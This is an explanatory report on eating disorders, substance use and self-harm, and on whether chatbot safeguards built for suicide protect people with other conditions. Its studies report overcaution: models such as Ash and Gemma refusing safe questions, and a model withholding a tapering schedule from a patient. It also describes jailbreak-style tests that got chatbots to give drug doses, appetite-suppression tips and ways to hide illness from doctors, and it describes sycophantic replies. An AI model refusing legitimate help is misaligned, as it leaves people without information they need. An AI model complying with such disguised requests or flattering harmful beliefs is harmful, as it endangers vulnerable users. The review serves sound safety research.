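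The physical danger of an eating disorder can build for months without feeling like an emergency. A starved body saves energy by slowing the heart and lowering blood pressure and temperature. The person may still be going to school and exercising, and routine blood tests can look normal until late in the illness. Repeated vomiting can disturb the salts that keep the heartbeat regular, whatever the person weighs. Someone who began at a high weight and lost a lot of it quickly can be very ill without looking thin. According to BMJ Best Practice's *NICE summary*, NICE therefore tells clinicians not to base treatment decisions on a single measure such as body mass index. People with eating disorders die from heart problems, other complications of malnutrition, and suicide.

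Starting to eat again is also dangerous if a person is severely malnourished. A starving body burns mostly fat and runs down its stores of phosphate, potassium and magnesium. When the person eats carbohydrate, the body releases insulin, which moves these minerals from the blood into the cells. Blood levels can then fall far enough to cause heart failure, dangerous heart rhythms or seizures. This condition, called refeeding syndrome, typically begins within days of the first proper meals. Doctors prevent it by planning the increase in food and monitoring the blood. Telling people with anorexia to "just eat" doesn't help most of them and can endanger the most malnourished.

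First-line treatment for eating disorders is psychological and takes months. For adults with anorexia, NICE's *Eating disorders* (2025) recommends several therapies designed for the illness, including a form of cognitive behavioural therapy. Children and teenagers with anorexia get family therapy first, in which parents usually take charge of meals at the start. Many patients do not recover fully even with treatment. Vasey, Besag and colleagues (2024), in *The NICE guideline for the recognition and treatment of eating disorders*, stress early care from specialist services close to home. Clinicians who suspect an eating disorder should refer the patient at once.

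According to Healthcare Management's *Online therapies recommended for eating disorders*, NICE allows services to offer an online self-help programme to people aged 16 and over with bulimia or binge eating disorder. The programme follows a set course of therapy, and a doctor can monitor patients during it, so it is a poor guide to the effects of an open-ended chat.

Suicidal patients and patients with eating disorders are often treated by separate services. *The effect of the SAFE intervention on post-discharge suicidal behavior*, a Danish study of safety plans and follow-up after discharge from psychiatric hospital, excluded patients whose main diagnosis was an eating disorder because they already attended specialised clinics. That division makes sense for treatment, but it means the study can't show whether the programme would prevent suicide among these patients.

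### Alcohol and other drugs

Most people who mention alcohol or drugs don't have a disorder. In New Zealand, about three quarters of adults drank alcohol in the past year and almost a fifth used an illegal drug (Crossin, Ryder and colleagues, 2026, *Alcohol and Other Drug harm reduction literature review*). Of those who drank, 22% drank hazardously. A classifier that treats any mention of drinking as a warning sign would mostly flag people who don't need help.

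People who are dependent on a drug keep using it partly for the effect and partly to avoid feeling ill without it. Many also use it to cope with problems such as pain, insomnia or bad memories. They often see the drug as both a help and a problem, and may want to cut down but not quit. Crossin and colleagues count the threat of prosecution among the sources of drug harm because it discourages people from seeking help and adds to stigma. A chatbot that responds with a reminder about the law could do the same on a small scale.

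Stopping suddenly can kill a person who depends on alcohol or on benzodiazepines, the family of sedatives that includes alprazolam. Both strengthen the brain's main calming signal, and with long, heavy use the brain compensates by becoming more excitable. When the person stops, the extra excitability remains and may cause shaking, sweating, hallucinations or seizures. Severe alcohol withdrawal can lead to delirium, a state of confusion and agitation that can be fatal without treatment. Withdrawal symptoms usually begin within a day of the last drink, but may take a week or more to appear after the last dose of a long-acting benzodiazepine. Doctors therefore reduce benzodiazepines gradually, and manage severe alcohol withdrawal with medication and close observation.

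By contrast, withdrawal from opioids such as heroin, fentanyl and prescription painkillers is miserable but seldom fatal by itself. The greater danger comes afterwards. Opioids kill by suppressing breathing, and a regular user's body adapts to doses that would stop another person's breathing. This tolerance fades over days and weeks without the drug, so returning to the old dose can be fatal. People leaving prison, hospital or a detoxification programme are at particular risk. Congratulating someone on two weeks without heroin is kind, but a reply that doesn't mention the lost tolerance omits a fact that could save their life.

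Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose by pushing the drug off the receptors through which it suppresses breathing. It works within minutes, and a bystander with little training can give it. It may wear off before the opioid does, so the person still needs an ambulance, and it has no effect on alcohol or benzodiazepines. Naloxone clearly reverses overdoses, but it is harder to measure how many lives public distribution saves, because nobody could ethically withhold naloxone from half of the people who need it. Crossin and colleagues describe a smaller evidence base for New Zealand's naloxone programme, which is fairly new and has limited supplies of the nasal form.

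The same review found strong evidence that needle exchanges and drug checking, in which a service tests a sample to identify its contents, are effective and worth their cost in New Zealand. Evidence for harm reduction in general is consistent but often less certain, because most of it comes from observational studies rather than randomised trials. Crossin and colleagues did not cover prevention, so their findings apply to people who already use drugs and don't show how the same information would affect a curious thirteen-year-old.

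First-line treatment depends on the drug. For opioid dependence, doctors prescribe a steady dose of a longer-acting opioid such as methadone or buprenorphine, which prevents withdrawal and keeps tolerance from dropping. People on this treatment die at much lower rates than people who have stopped it. For alcohol dependence, treatment usually combines safe withdrawal and talking therapy, often with medication to prevent relapse. Someone who drinks too much but isn't dependent may need only a short conversation and a plan for cutting down. Crossin and colleagues found the trials of drug treatments too varied to support strong conclusions about individual methods. In the more promising programmes they describe, patients help choose their goals, and abstinence is one of several options.

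### When one person has more than one problem

These conditions often occur together. Among adolescents being treated for depression who injured themselves without suicidal intent, 97% reported suicidal thoughts and about half had attempted suicide, according to *Non-suicidal self-injury function*. The rates are probably lower among other teenagers who self-injure. *High-risk group and functional subtypes of non-suicidal self-injury in young adults* reports that 40% to 70% of adolescent patients self-injure, and describes a long-term study in which self-injury raised the risk of later substance abuse.

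Alcohol is also closely linked to suicide. WHO names alcohol use disorders and depression as the mental health conditions most clearly associated with suicide in rich countries, and adds that many suicides happen impulsively in a crisis. Studies of the legal drinking age suggest that alcohol is partly a cause. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which deaths by suicide rose by 16% when young Americans turned 21 and could legally buy alcohol. Another study it cites estimates that raising the drinking age to 21 prevents about 600 suicides a year.

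Eating disorders overlap with both self-harm and substance use. NICE tells clinicians assessing a suspected eating disorder to check for alcohol and drug misuse and for suicide risk, which suggests that these combinations are not rare. The physical dangers can also add up. A woman with bulimia who drinks heavily may lose potassium through vomiting and become malnourished through alcohol, which puts her heart at greater risk than either problem alone.

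Saltz and Leibowicz discuss suicide and non-suicidal self-injury together because the two often occur in the same people and are hard for AI systems to tell apart, but they add that detailed guidance should treat them separately. Overlap is a good reason to ask about suicide in all of these conditions, but a much weaker reason to give the same reply for each, because a person with two problems can be harmed by the wrong advice on either.

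| | Suicidal crisis | Non-suicidal self-injury | Eating disorder | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning signs** | Hopelessness, feeling like a burden, saying goodbye; sometimes none | Fresh or unexplained injuries, overwhelming emotion, shame | Fear of weight gain, rigid food rules, fainting; often pride instead of distress | Loss of control, needing more for the same effect, feeling ill without it |
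| **Time scale** | Often hours, and the danger can return | Relief in minutes; suicide risk rises over months or years | Months or years, then sudden medical danger that can continue into refeeding | Minutes to hours for overdose, days for withdrawal, years for chronic disease |
| **Effect of factual detail** | Details of methods are dangerous; knowing that crises pass can help | Details of methods are dangerous; first aid for wounds can help | Figures for weight or food can become targets; facts about medical danger can help | Facts about interactions, tolerance and overdose signs can save lives |
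| **Effect of "just stop"** | Promises may lead the person to hide suicidal thoughts | Removes a way of coping without replacing it | Rarely works; sudden refeeding can be dangerous | Can cause seizures with alcohol or benzodiazepines; abstinence from opioids lowers tolerance |
| **Right referral** | Crisis line or emergency services now, then safety planning and follow-up | Assessment by a doctor or mental health service; emergency care for serious wounds or suicidal intent | Specialist eating disorder service at once; emergency care if physically unstable | Alcohol and drug service or harm reduction programme; emergency care for overdose or severe withdrawal |

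## Do chatbot safeguards built for suicide protect people with other conditions?

Safeguards built for suicide seem to give people with other conditions little protection, though the gap varies a lot between studies. Part of the gap comes from how the safeguards are designed. A classifier that shows a helpline when someone mentions suicide does nothing for a person who asks how to eat less, unless that person also mentions suicide. Training can have a wider effect because it changes how a model answers everyone.

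Developers had good reasons to start with suicide. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, advised him about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. According to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, ChatGPT has since become better at detecting distress, calming conversations and directing people to help. Two Northeastern researchers tested chatbots shortly before the lawsuit and again a year later, when they included many more conditions.

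### Sixteen conditions at Northeastern

The earlier tests covered only suicide and self-harm. In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, Schoene and Canca (2025) used a series of messages to get past chatbots' safety filters. The chatbots gave detailed instructions even though the user had revealed their intentions.

The follow-up, *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!* (Schoene, Canca and colleagues, 2026), tested six commercial models on 16 conditions from the DSM-5, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. It used four kinds of prompt designed to get round safeguards. The safeguards now held reliably for suicide and self-harm, but not for the other conditions. For eating disorders, substance use disorder and major depression, failure rates reached as much as 100%, though typical rates may be much lower.

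Northeastern University reports that researchers tested eight chatbots on sensitive mental health questions. The most recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had a failure rate of 81%. Anthropic's Claude did best, and xAI's Grok did as well as Claude Sonnet. Failures were more likely when the researchers hid the purpose of a question than when they said openly that a fictional user meant to take drugs or restrict food. Chatbots supplied drug doses, ways to suppress appetite and tips for hiding postpartum depression from doctors, even when the fictional user was a minor.

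The contrast between conditions is good evidence that better protection against suicide did not spread to other conditions by itself. The 81% figure is harder to interpret because it combines conditions as different as insomnia and bipolar disorder, which hides the differences that Schoene and colleagues want developers to address. Claude also ranked safest because it refused most often. Refusing to help someone hide an illness from a doctor is sensible, but refusing a question about drug doses can cause omission harm, and a measure that treats refusal as success doesn't count that harm.

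The level of protection didn't match the danger either. Canca reports that some models responded much more cautiously to gambling or insomnia than to eating disorders or bipolar disorder. Eating disorders and bipolar disorder are the more dangerous conditions. Rules that developers wrote for other purposes, such as limits on advice about gambling or sleeping pills, may explain some of the difference.

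Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, described a similar pattern in November 2025. Its experts sent thousands of queries to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where the company offered them, according to Briefly's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but still failed on anxiety, depression, ADHD, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* quotes the finding that models often gave suitable scripted replies in short exchanges, but their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer ones.

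Conversation length may explain part of the difference between conditions. One explicit statement about suicide can trigger a scripted response, but signs of an eating disorder often emerge over several messages, such as a skipped lunch in one and a punishing new running routine ten messages later. A chatbot that checked each message separately would miss this pattern even if its developer had given eating disorders their own category.

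### The same test on three topics

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of how chatbots handle suicide, eating disorders and substance use. It compared three of OpenAI's general models with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, employs Stamatis and three of the five other researchers, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The study dates from January 2026, so all the models are now fairly old.

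Stamatis and colleagues used 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had tested ChatGPT with them in 2025. Ten prompts concern suicide and self-harm, ten eating disorders and ten substance use. The researchers sent each model each prompt 100 times, then sent a follow-up message that gave the request a harmless-sounding purpose. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was harmful.

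| Harmful answers | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Ash, after the follow-up | 10.0% | 18.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| GPT-5, after the follow-up | 13% | 34% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.1, after the follow-up | 54% | 83% | 69% |

For GPT-5.2, the newest of the general models, Stamatis and colleagues report 29%, 54% and 45% before the follow-up, but their significance tests for that model don't match those percentages, so either the percentages or the tests must be wrong. The tests for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 do match the percentages reported for those models.

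Suicide and self-harm had the lowest rate of harmful answers in every row except Ash's second. The follow-up message hardly changed GPT-5's rate of harmful answers about suicide, but nearly doubled its rate for eating disorders. GPT-5's offers to continue the conversation also suggest that OpenAI had given suicide special treatment. It made such offers in 20% of its first answers about suicide and self-harm, compared with 65% for eating disorders and 60% for substance use. After the follow-up, it made them about 90% of the time on all three topics.

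The rate of harmful answers differed more between models than between topics. GPT-5.1 gave more harmful answers about suicide than GPT-5 gave about eating disorders or drugs. Choosing GPT-5 over GPT-5.1 would therefore have done more for people with eating disorders than making GPT-5.1 as safe on eating disorders as it was on suicide.

The comparison is also less precise than the large number of runs suggests. Each topic had only ten prompts, and repeating them a hundred times shows how a model handles those prompts rather than the topic in general. One prompt that always gets a harmful answer adds ten percentage points, so a single prompt could account for the gap between GPT-5's 12% for suicide and 18% for eating disorders. The prompts on one topic may also have been harder to answer safely than those on another.

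SimpleSafetyTests, a set of bluntly dangerous requests, puts suicide, self-harm and eating disorders in one category. In that category, all three OpenAI models gave safe answers 100% of the time, and Ash did so 99.95% of the time. A developer who relied on that score would not have known that GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers to more than half of the other set's prompts about eating disorders. GPT-5.1 also gave harmful answers to 44% of that set's prompts about suicide and self-harm, so the main problem was that the blunt requests were too easy, not that the category was merged.

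Stamatis and colleagues also reran Schoene and Canca's 2025 tests about suicide and self-harm. For each of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, at least 98.9% of replies were safe. Each suicide conversation had 11 replies, though, so GPT-5.2's 12 unsafe replies could have come from as many as 12 of its 100 conversations. GPT-4o, an older model from the original study, also did nearly perfectly in the rerun, so some of the apparent progress may come from differences in how the two teams ran and judged the tests. For example, Stamatis and colleagues used GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface instead of ChatGPT.

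### Why Ash's scores look so good

Ash gave far fewer harmful answers than the general models on all three topics. Stamatis and colleagues tested it without its separate safety classifier, which monitors users' messages only for suicide and self-injury. Its better answers about eating disorders and drugs must therefore come from the model itself, which Slingshot trained on psychotherapy records and expert-annotated examples. This suggests that training can protect people with several conditions at once, which a suicide classifier can't do.

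But Ash also avoided many questions that it could have answered safely. Another test used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk. The lowest grade includes requests for national statistics and a question about whether a type of gun law reduces suicide. OpenAI's models answered these directly every time, while Ash did so only 5% of the time. The next grade includes a question from someone who wants to know how to help a suicidal friend. Ash directly answered 27% of the questions in that grade, and OpenAI's models answered about 90%.

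The researchers say Ash adjusted its directness to the level of risk more appropriately than the general models did. Ash did become very cautious with the most dangerous questions, but it answered medium-risk questions directly more often (18%) than the lowest-risk ones (5%), when it should have done the opposite. Its low rate of harmful answers about eating disorders and drugs may partly come from the same reluctance to answer directly. The comparison across the three topics counted only commission harm, so it can't show whether Ash was using good judgement or being evasive.

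The researchers then examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash from September and December 2025, this time with the classifier running. An AI judge picked out 800 that might involve suicide or self-injury. Among these, psychologists confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. Ash itself provided crisis resources in 77 of them, and the remaining three all concerned self-injury without suicidal intent. The classifier may have missed more, because the psychologists did not review any conversations outside those 800.

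One of the three conversations shows how a measure designed for suicide can misjudge help for another problem. A user had an urge to cut herself, and Ash talked with her until it passed but gave no helpline number. She later wrote that "the urge went away" and praised the chatbot. The study counted the conversation as a failure because its standard was whether the user received crisis resources. The reply dealt with what had brought her to the chatbot, although one grateful comment doesn't prove that it was safe, and self-injury does raise the longer-term risk of suicide.

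The audit of real conversations supports the claim that a classifier and a well-trained model together catch nearly all the suicidal users they are designed to catch. There was no equivalent audit for eating disorders or substance use, and this one can't show how Ash treated a user who was starving or going through alcohol withdrawal.

### A study that found the opposite

In one study, harmful replies were especially common when messages involved suicide or self-harm. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, sorted messages from 12 public mental health datasets into six kinds of crisis: suicidal thoughts, self-harm without a wish to die, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. They had no category for eating disorders. They gave 2,046 messages to five models, three times each, and had an AI judge rate the replies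 from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

This seems to contradict the Northeastern result, but the models were different, and several were small, cheap versions sold for high-volume use. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast did so much more often. The rating scale may also play a part, since a curt reply that is unhelpful to someone having a panic attack could reasonably get the lowest rating if the person wants to die. Replies about suicide could then have been rated harmful more often because the stakes were higher, not because the safeguards were weaker.

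The studies also tested different abilities. Schoene and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would withhold dangerous information from someone trying to extract it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether it would respond well to a person describing a crisis, and found that all five models handled indirect signs of danger poorly and relied heavily on stock replies. The journal version, Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026), repeats this criticism. A chatbot can withhold dangerous information and still respond poorly to someone in crisis. The suicide safeguards that look strong in the Northeastern tests may therefore be strong mainly at refusing, and may help suicidal people less than the scores suggest.

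Each message in the study received only one label, which limits what the study can show about overlapping conditions. A message about both withdrawal and suicidal thoughts, for example, counted under only one of them. GPT-4o mini labeled the test messages and was also one of the models tested. The researchers chose it because its labels had matched those of human experts most closely on a smaller set of messages.

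### Can a fix for one condition hurt people with another?

Some well-meant chatbot replies make certain conditions worse, rather than merely failing to help. Reassurance comforts most people, but it helps keep obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) going. If someone with OCD asks whether touching a door handle has contaminated them and the chatbot says they are fine, the relief makes them more likely to ask again the next time they have a doubt, so they never learn to tolerate doubt. Someone with psychosis who believes the neighbours are spying on them may become more convinced if a chatbot agrees. Enthusiastic replies can encourage a person with mania to sleep even less.

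Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, call this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. They built a test called SIM-VAIL to look for it. It simulates users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each user also has one of six aims:

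- to have a belief confirmed;
- to get permission for or help with something risky;
- to be reassured or to avoid something frightening;
- to become close to the chatbot and depend on it;
- to play down symptoms;
- to glorify distress or an extreme mental state.

Each of the 30 kinds of user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and was told to draw out unsafe behaviour without directly asking for dangerous instructions. Each conversation lasted at most ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored it from 1 to 10 on 13 aspects of mental health risk, such as reinforcing false beliefs, encouraging dependence and enabling self-harm.

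The results partly support treating mental health risk as a single category. The researchers used principal component analysis, a method for finding scores that rise and fall together. A single factor explained 62.4% of the variation in the 13 scores. It separated conversations with good therapeutic quality from those in which the chatbot flattered the user, reinforced harmful beliefs and helped with risky plans. A chatbot that did badly on one of these measures usually did badly on the others, so a developer might improve many of them together.

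The 62.4% figure may overstate how much the harms have in common. Two of the 13 scores are overall ratings, which naturally correlate with the rest. The same AI judge gave all the scores for a conversation, so a bad general impression could have worsened all of them. Large differences between chatbots also contribute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour and GPT-5, the next best, averaged 3.02, while Grok 4 was the worst of the nine. If some chatbots are more careful than others with every user, the 13 scores will rise and fall together even if the conditions need quite different replies.

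The kind of harm differed between conditions. A second factor, which explained 8.5% of the variation, separated harm through dependence, avoidance and reassurance from stigma and harm to other people. Conversations about depression, OCD and insecure attachment tended towards dependence and reassurance, while those about mania and psychosis tended towards stigma and harm to others. The two Grok models behaved much like the other chatbots in conversations about OCD, but were far more dangerous in those about mania. Their developer would have missed this danger by testing them only on OCD.

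The evidence that fixing one harm makes another worse is much weaker. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, a February 2026 preprint, suggested that "mitigation targeting one harm domain can exacerbate others". The version published in *Nature Medicine* in August says only that improvements "may involve trade-offs". The softer wording is closer to the evidence, which consists of patterns in how scores vary between conversations. Demonstrating a trade-off would require changing a chatbot to reduce one harm and then measuring a rise in another. Weilnhammer and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that becomes more empathetic and less willing to help with harmful plans, but also makes users more dependent on it. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

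The researchers tested whether a single better reply could change the course of a conversation. In 482 conversations, they took the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply, rewrote it to be safer, and let the conversation continue both with and without the change. With the rewrite, later replies were less concerning by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, and the difference lasted for at least five exchanges. This shows that some improvements are possible without an obvious downside. But each rewrite was tailored to one conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how a general rule such as "always offer reassurance" would affect people with different conditions.

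The OCD results also fit the theory poorly. OCD is perhaps the clearest example of how kindness can reinforce an illness, yet conversations with simulated OCD patients scored lowest for concerning behaviour, as did conversations in which users mainly wanted reassurance. Either the chatbots handled these requests fairly well, or the judge tended to overlook harm in comforting replies.

A small difference in what a reply supports can determine whether it is harmful. A reviewer in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) objected that emotional validation is foundational to good therapy for psychosis. A therapist might tell a patient that being watched sounds terrifying, without agreeing that anybody is watching. The final paper therefore treats validation as concerning only when it does something like endorse a harmful belief, discourage the person from seeking help or increase dependence. The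 same reviewer noted that people who know nothing about OCD usually offer reassurance too. Weilnhammer and colleagues answer that chatbots should meet a higher standard than untrained people because chatbots are always available, reach many people and can seem authoritative.

Doctors often disagreed about which replies were harmful. After reviewers asked for more human checking, 27 doctors rated a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the AI judge's and 0.41 with one another's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another doctor, but neither was very reliable on a single exchange. Only ten of the doctors named a specialty, and none of them was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team, who rated whole conversations, agreed with the judge more closely than the doctors did.

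SIM-VAIL provides no direct evidence on eating disorders or substance use, because none of its simulated users had either. It also tested the models without the extra safeguards that companies add to their consumer products. The University of Oxford, which helped lead the work, warns that the results do not estimate how often concerning replies occur in ordinary use, since the simulated users were trying to provoke them. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, apart from Grok. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may well do better still.

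### Crisis responses in the middle of therapy

There is more direct evidence that a standard safety response can interfere with prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder in which the patient repeatedly recounts a traumatic memory in detail. The therapist lets the patient get upset during this planned exercise so that the patient learns that the memory is bearable and the fear fades. Calming the patient too early interrupts that learning.

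*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from this therapy. The models also did 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy in which a patient examines a distorted thought, plus 29 more severe versions. Three AI judges scored the answers on scales from 0 to 1.

All four models acknowledged the patient's feelings very well, scoring about 0.91 to 1.00. But in the most severe exposure scenarios, three of them scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for whether the reply suited the therapy, and two scored zero for following its procedure. The models brought patients back to the present during the exercise, gave false reassurance, inserted crisis resources and declined to challenge distorted thoughts that mentioned self-harm. Each of these would be a reasonable precaution with a stranger who might be suicidal.

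The problem was milder in the cognitive exercises. As the scenarios became more severe, the share of the task that one model completed fell from 92% to 71%. The most advanced model's score for keeping safety messages from interfering with the exercise fell from 0.99 to 0.61. A test of warmth alone would have missed this, because the models still sounded caring as they abandoned the treatment.

Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, in which developers reward models for being agreeable and cautious. This plausibly explains the misplaced crisis resources, but the models may have followed the therapy poorly simply because they never properly learned prolonged exposure. Comparing versions of the same model with and without safety training would separate the two explanations. The study also measured only how well replies fitted the therapy, not whether any patient got worse.

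It is also unclear whether a chatbot should continue an exposure exercise with a severely distressed person. Unlike a therapist, an ordinary chatbot can't see the person, doesn't know their history and can't stay with them afterwards, so interrupting may be safer when someone starts describing a trauma alone at night. The case for interrupting is much weaker for a product that offers exposure therapy under a clinician's supervision, where general safety responses could prevent the treatment from working.

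## Does refusing and giving a helpline work for eating disorders and drug use?

Refusing and giving a helpline seldom works well for eating disorders or drug use. People with eating disorders often ask the same questions about food and exercise as everyone else, so a chatbot may not detect the disorder. Questions about drugs are easy to spot, but a refusal can withhold a fact that would keep someone alive. Answering freely is dangerous too. Two families have sued OpenAI over deaths that they link to ChatGPT's advice on taking drugs or stopping a medicine.

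### When the dangerous question looks ordinary

Suppose two women ask a chatbot for a week of light dinners. One is tired of takeaways. The other has anorexia, already skips lunch, and wants to eat less at night too. Refusing all diet questions would deny the first woman a harmless answer, but answering them all would help the second to starve. A helpline number suits neither, since the first isn't ill and the second may not believe that she is. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) objects to refusal in this area on similar grounds, arguing that it treats ordinary worries about food as illness and denies people useful guidance.

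The signs of an eating disorder are often indirect. Someone may mention guilt after a meal or a fear of eating with other people. They may also use slang such as "UGW" (ultimate goal weight) from pro-anorexia forums, where users encourage one another to lose weight.

Winecoff and Klyman worked with clinical experts to sort the harms that generative AI can do in this area into seven kinds:

- general health advice that ignores the person's situation, such as standard tips for losing weight;
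- encouragement of disordered behaviour, such as severe restriction or compulsive exercise;
- help with hiding symptoms from family or doctors;
- "thinspiration", meaning text or images that glorify extreme thinness;
- support for negative beliefs about oneself and comparisons with other people;
- too much attention to weight and shape;
- narrow views of eating disorders, such as the belief that only thin young women get them.

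A refusal rule can catch many requests for thinspiration or for help hiding symptoms, because their wording often makes them recognisable. The other harms can all occur in a friendly answer to a question that nobody would want to ban. For example, a chatbot that praises a user's discipline and suggests a smaller breakfast may cause several of these harms at once.

### Does it help to say that you are ill?

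Wang, Chu and colleagues used these seven harms to grade answers to 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum. They tested three open-weight models (GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6), which anyone can download. Each model answered every question once without a user profile and 16 times with a short invented one. Each profile gave two of the user's race, gender and body size, and about 70% of the profiles also mentioned an eating disorder. Claude then graded each answer on each of the seven harms, giving two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. An answer's score was its total out of 14, expressed as a percentage.

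High-risk answers were about twice as common without a profile as with one. The models often failed to react to clues in the questions themselves. When the profile mentioned an eating disorder, the safety score rose by 10 to 14 percentage points, equivalent to moving one or two of the seven harms down a grade, from high to medium risk or from medium to low.

The models refused outright only 0.04% of the time, so nearly all of this improvement came from better answers. This is good evidence that a model can protect someone with an eating disorder while still talking to them about food. However, scores fell on narrow views of the illness. The models gave more careful advice but often didn't challenge a mistaken belief in the question, such as one about what an eating disorder looks like.

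Body size made a large difference. Gemma and GLM scored about 15 points higher when the profile gave a low body mass index than when it gave a high one, and Qwen scored 25 points higher. The gaps for gender and race were mostly below five points, with safer answers for women and for white users. Some extra caution with very thin people is reasonable, because the thin profiles also gave a low target weight, which is itself a warning sign. But a chatbot that is less cautious with heavier users may give harmful diet advice to someone who is just as ill.

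The scores probably make the models look somewhat safer than they are. A clinician graded a sample of the answers and agreed with Claude on 74% of the labels. When they disagreed, Claude usually gave the lower risk rating. But the clinician did not see the original questions, so the two were not judging quite the same thing. The test also covered only first replies, and users may reveal more or push harder as a conversation goes on.

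### What happens when a model does refuse

Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues tested refusal more directly in *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026). They built 11,712 prompts, each joining a context to a request, and labelled each part neutral or risky. "I want to eat well" is a neutral context and "I have anorexia" is a risky one. "Can I eat butter?" is a neutral request, while asking for a severely restrictive meal plan is a risky one. Three small open-weight models from 2024 answered the prompts. One co-author, a clinician who specialises in eating disorders, then rated 268 of the answers as safe or unsafe.

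| Unsafe answers | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral context, neutral request | 4% | 30% | 30% |
| Neutral context, risky request | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Risky context, neutral request | 91% | 0% | 43% |
| Risky context, risky request | 68% | 0% | 39% |

Pucci and colleagues highlight the 68% for Qwen when both parts were risky, but Qwen did even worse when a user mentioned an eating disorder and asked an ordinary question. Each percentage comes from only 21 to 23 answers, so small differences mean little. The models are also tiny and old by current standards, and these rates are weak evidence of what a leading chatbot would do today. The differences in when each model refused are more informative than the rates.

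Gemma looks perfect in the lower half of the table mainly because it refused to answer. Across the full set of prompts, it refused 94% of the ordinary requests that mentioned an eating disorder. A woman in recovery who asked whether she could eat butter would probably have got no answer. Yet Gemma answered all 21 of the rated risky requests that did not mention an illness, and 15 of those answers were unsafe. Refusing only when an illness is named denies ordinary help to people who disclose it and leaves those who don't unprotected. Protection also seemed weaker when people used less familiar terms for eating disorders.

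The clinician rated every full refusal as safe, which was almost inevitable because an answer counted as unsafe only if it gave or reinforced guidance about food that could sustain the illness. Among the 208 answers that did give advice, 44.7% were safe. Including the 60 refusals raises the figure to 57%, even though they helped no one. Other specialists the team consulted doubted that pointing people to an official factsheet would be enough, especially for isolated people looking for approval. They suggested a brief pause, or a question that makes the person think about why she is asking.

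The butter question is harder to answer than it looks, because some people with eating disorders repeatedly ask for permission to eat, and each reassuring yes can strengthen the habit. A lecture about fat and portion sizes is worse. But refusing suggests that butter is something to be careful about, which her illness already leads her to believe. A better reply might say that butter is an ordinary food, ask what is making the decision difficult, and refer her to the meal plan she agreed with her treatment team, if she has one.

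Adding a warning does not make a harmful answer safe. Some replies recommended a specialist but still supplied the meal plan, and the clinician rated these unsafe if the plan could worsen the illness. A helpline number at the end of a starvation diet protects the developer from some blame, but the user can still follow the diet.

Pucci and colleagues also report that nearly every answer to a neutral request contained "food noise", their term for language that can feed intrusive thoughts about eating. This finding is weaker because almost any normal advice about meals would match their word list, which includes "vegetables", "banana" and "slowly". Their clinician's complaints about answers that divided foods into good and bad are more persuasive.

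### Tessa

Tessa, a chatbot built for people at risk of eating disorders, has made the same mistake. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was closing its telephone helpline and directing people to Tessa and other resources. Tessa delivered a prevention programme, originally with replies its developers had written in advance. In a trial with 700 women at risk, those who used it became less preoccupied with their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

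The company that ran Tessa later added generative AI. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice, including to count calories and weigh herself regularly. The charity took the chatbot offline within days.

Much of this was standard advice for a healthy person who wants to lose weight. Tessa's users had come to it through an eating disorder charity, so it was already clear that they might be vulnerable. A system therefore has to change its replies as well as detect vulnerability. Helpline referrals also fail when the helpline closes, as this charity's did. A chatbot that kept giving out the charity's old number would have sent people to a line that nobody answered.

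### What a refusal withholds from a patient

Chatbots usually recognise when a question is about drugs, so the main issue is the harm a refusal can do. In *IatroBench*, a medical benchmark by Gringras, Claude Opus gave a psychiatrist a schedule for reducing alprazolam but withheld it from a patient who had ten days of tablets left.

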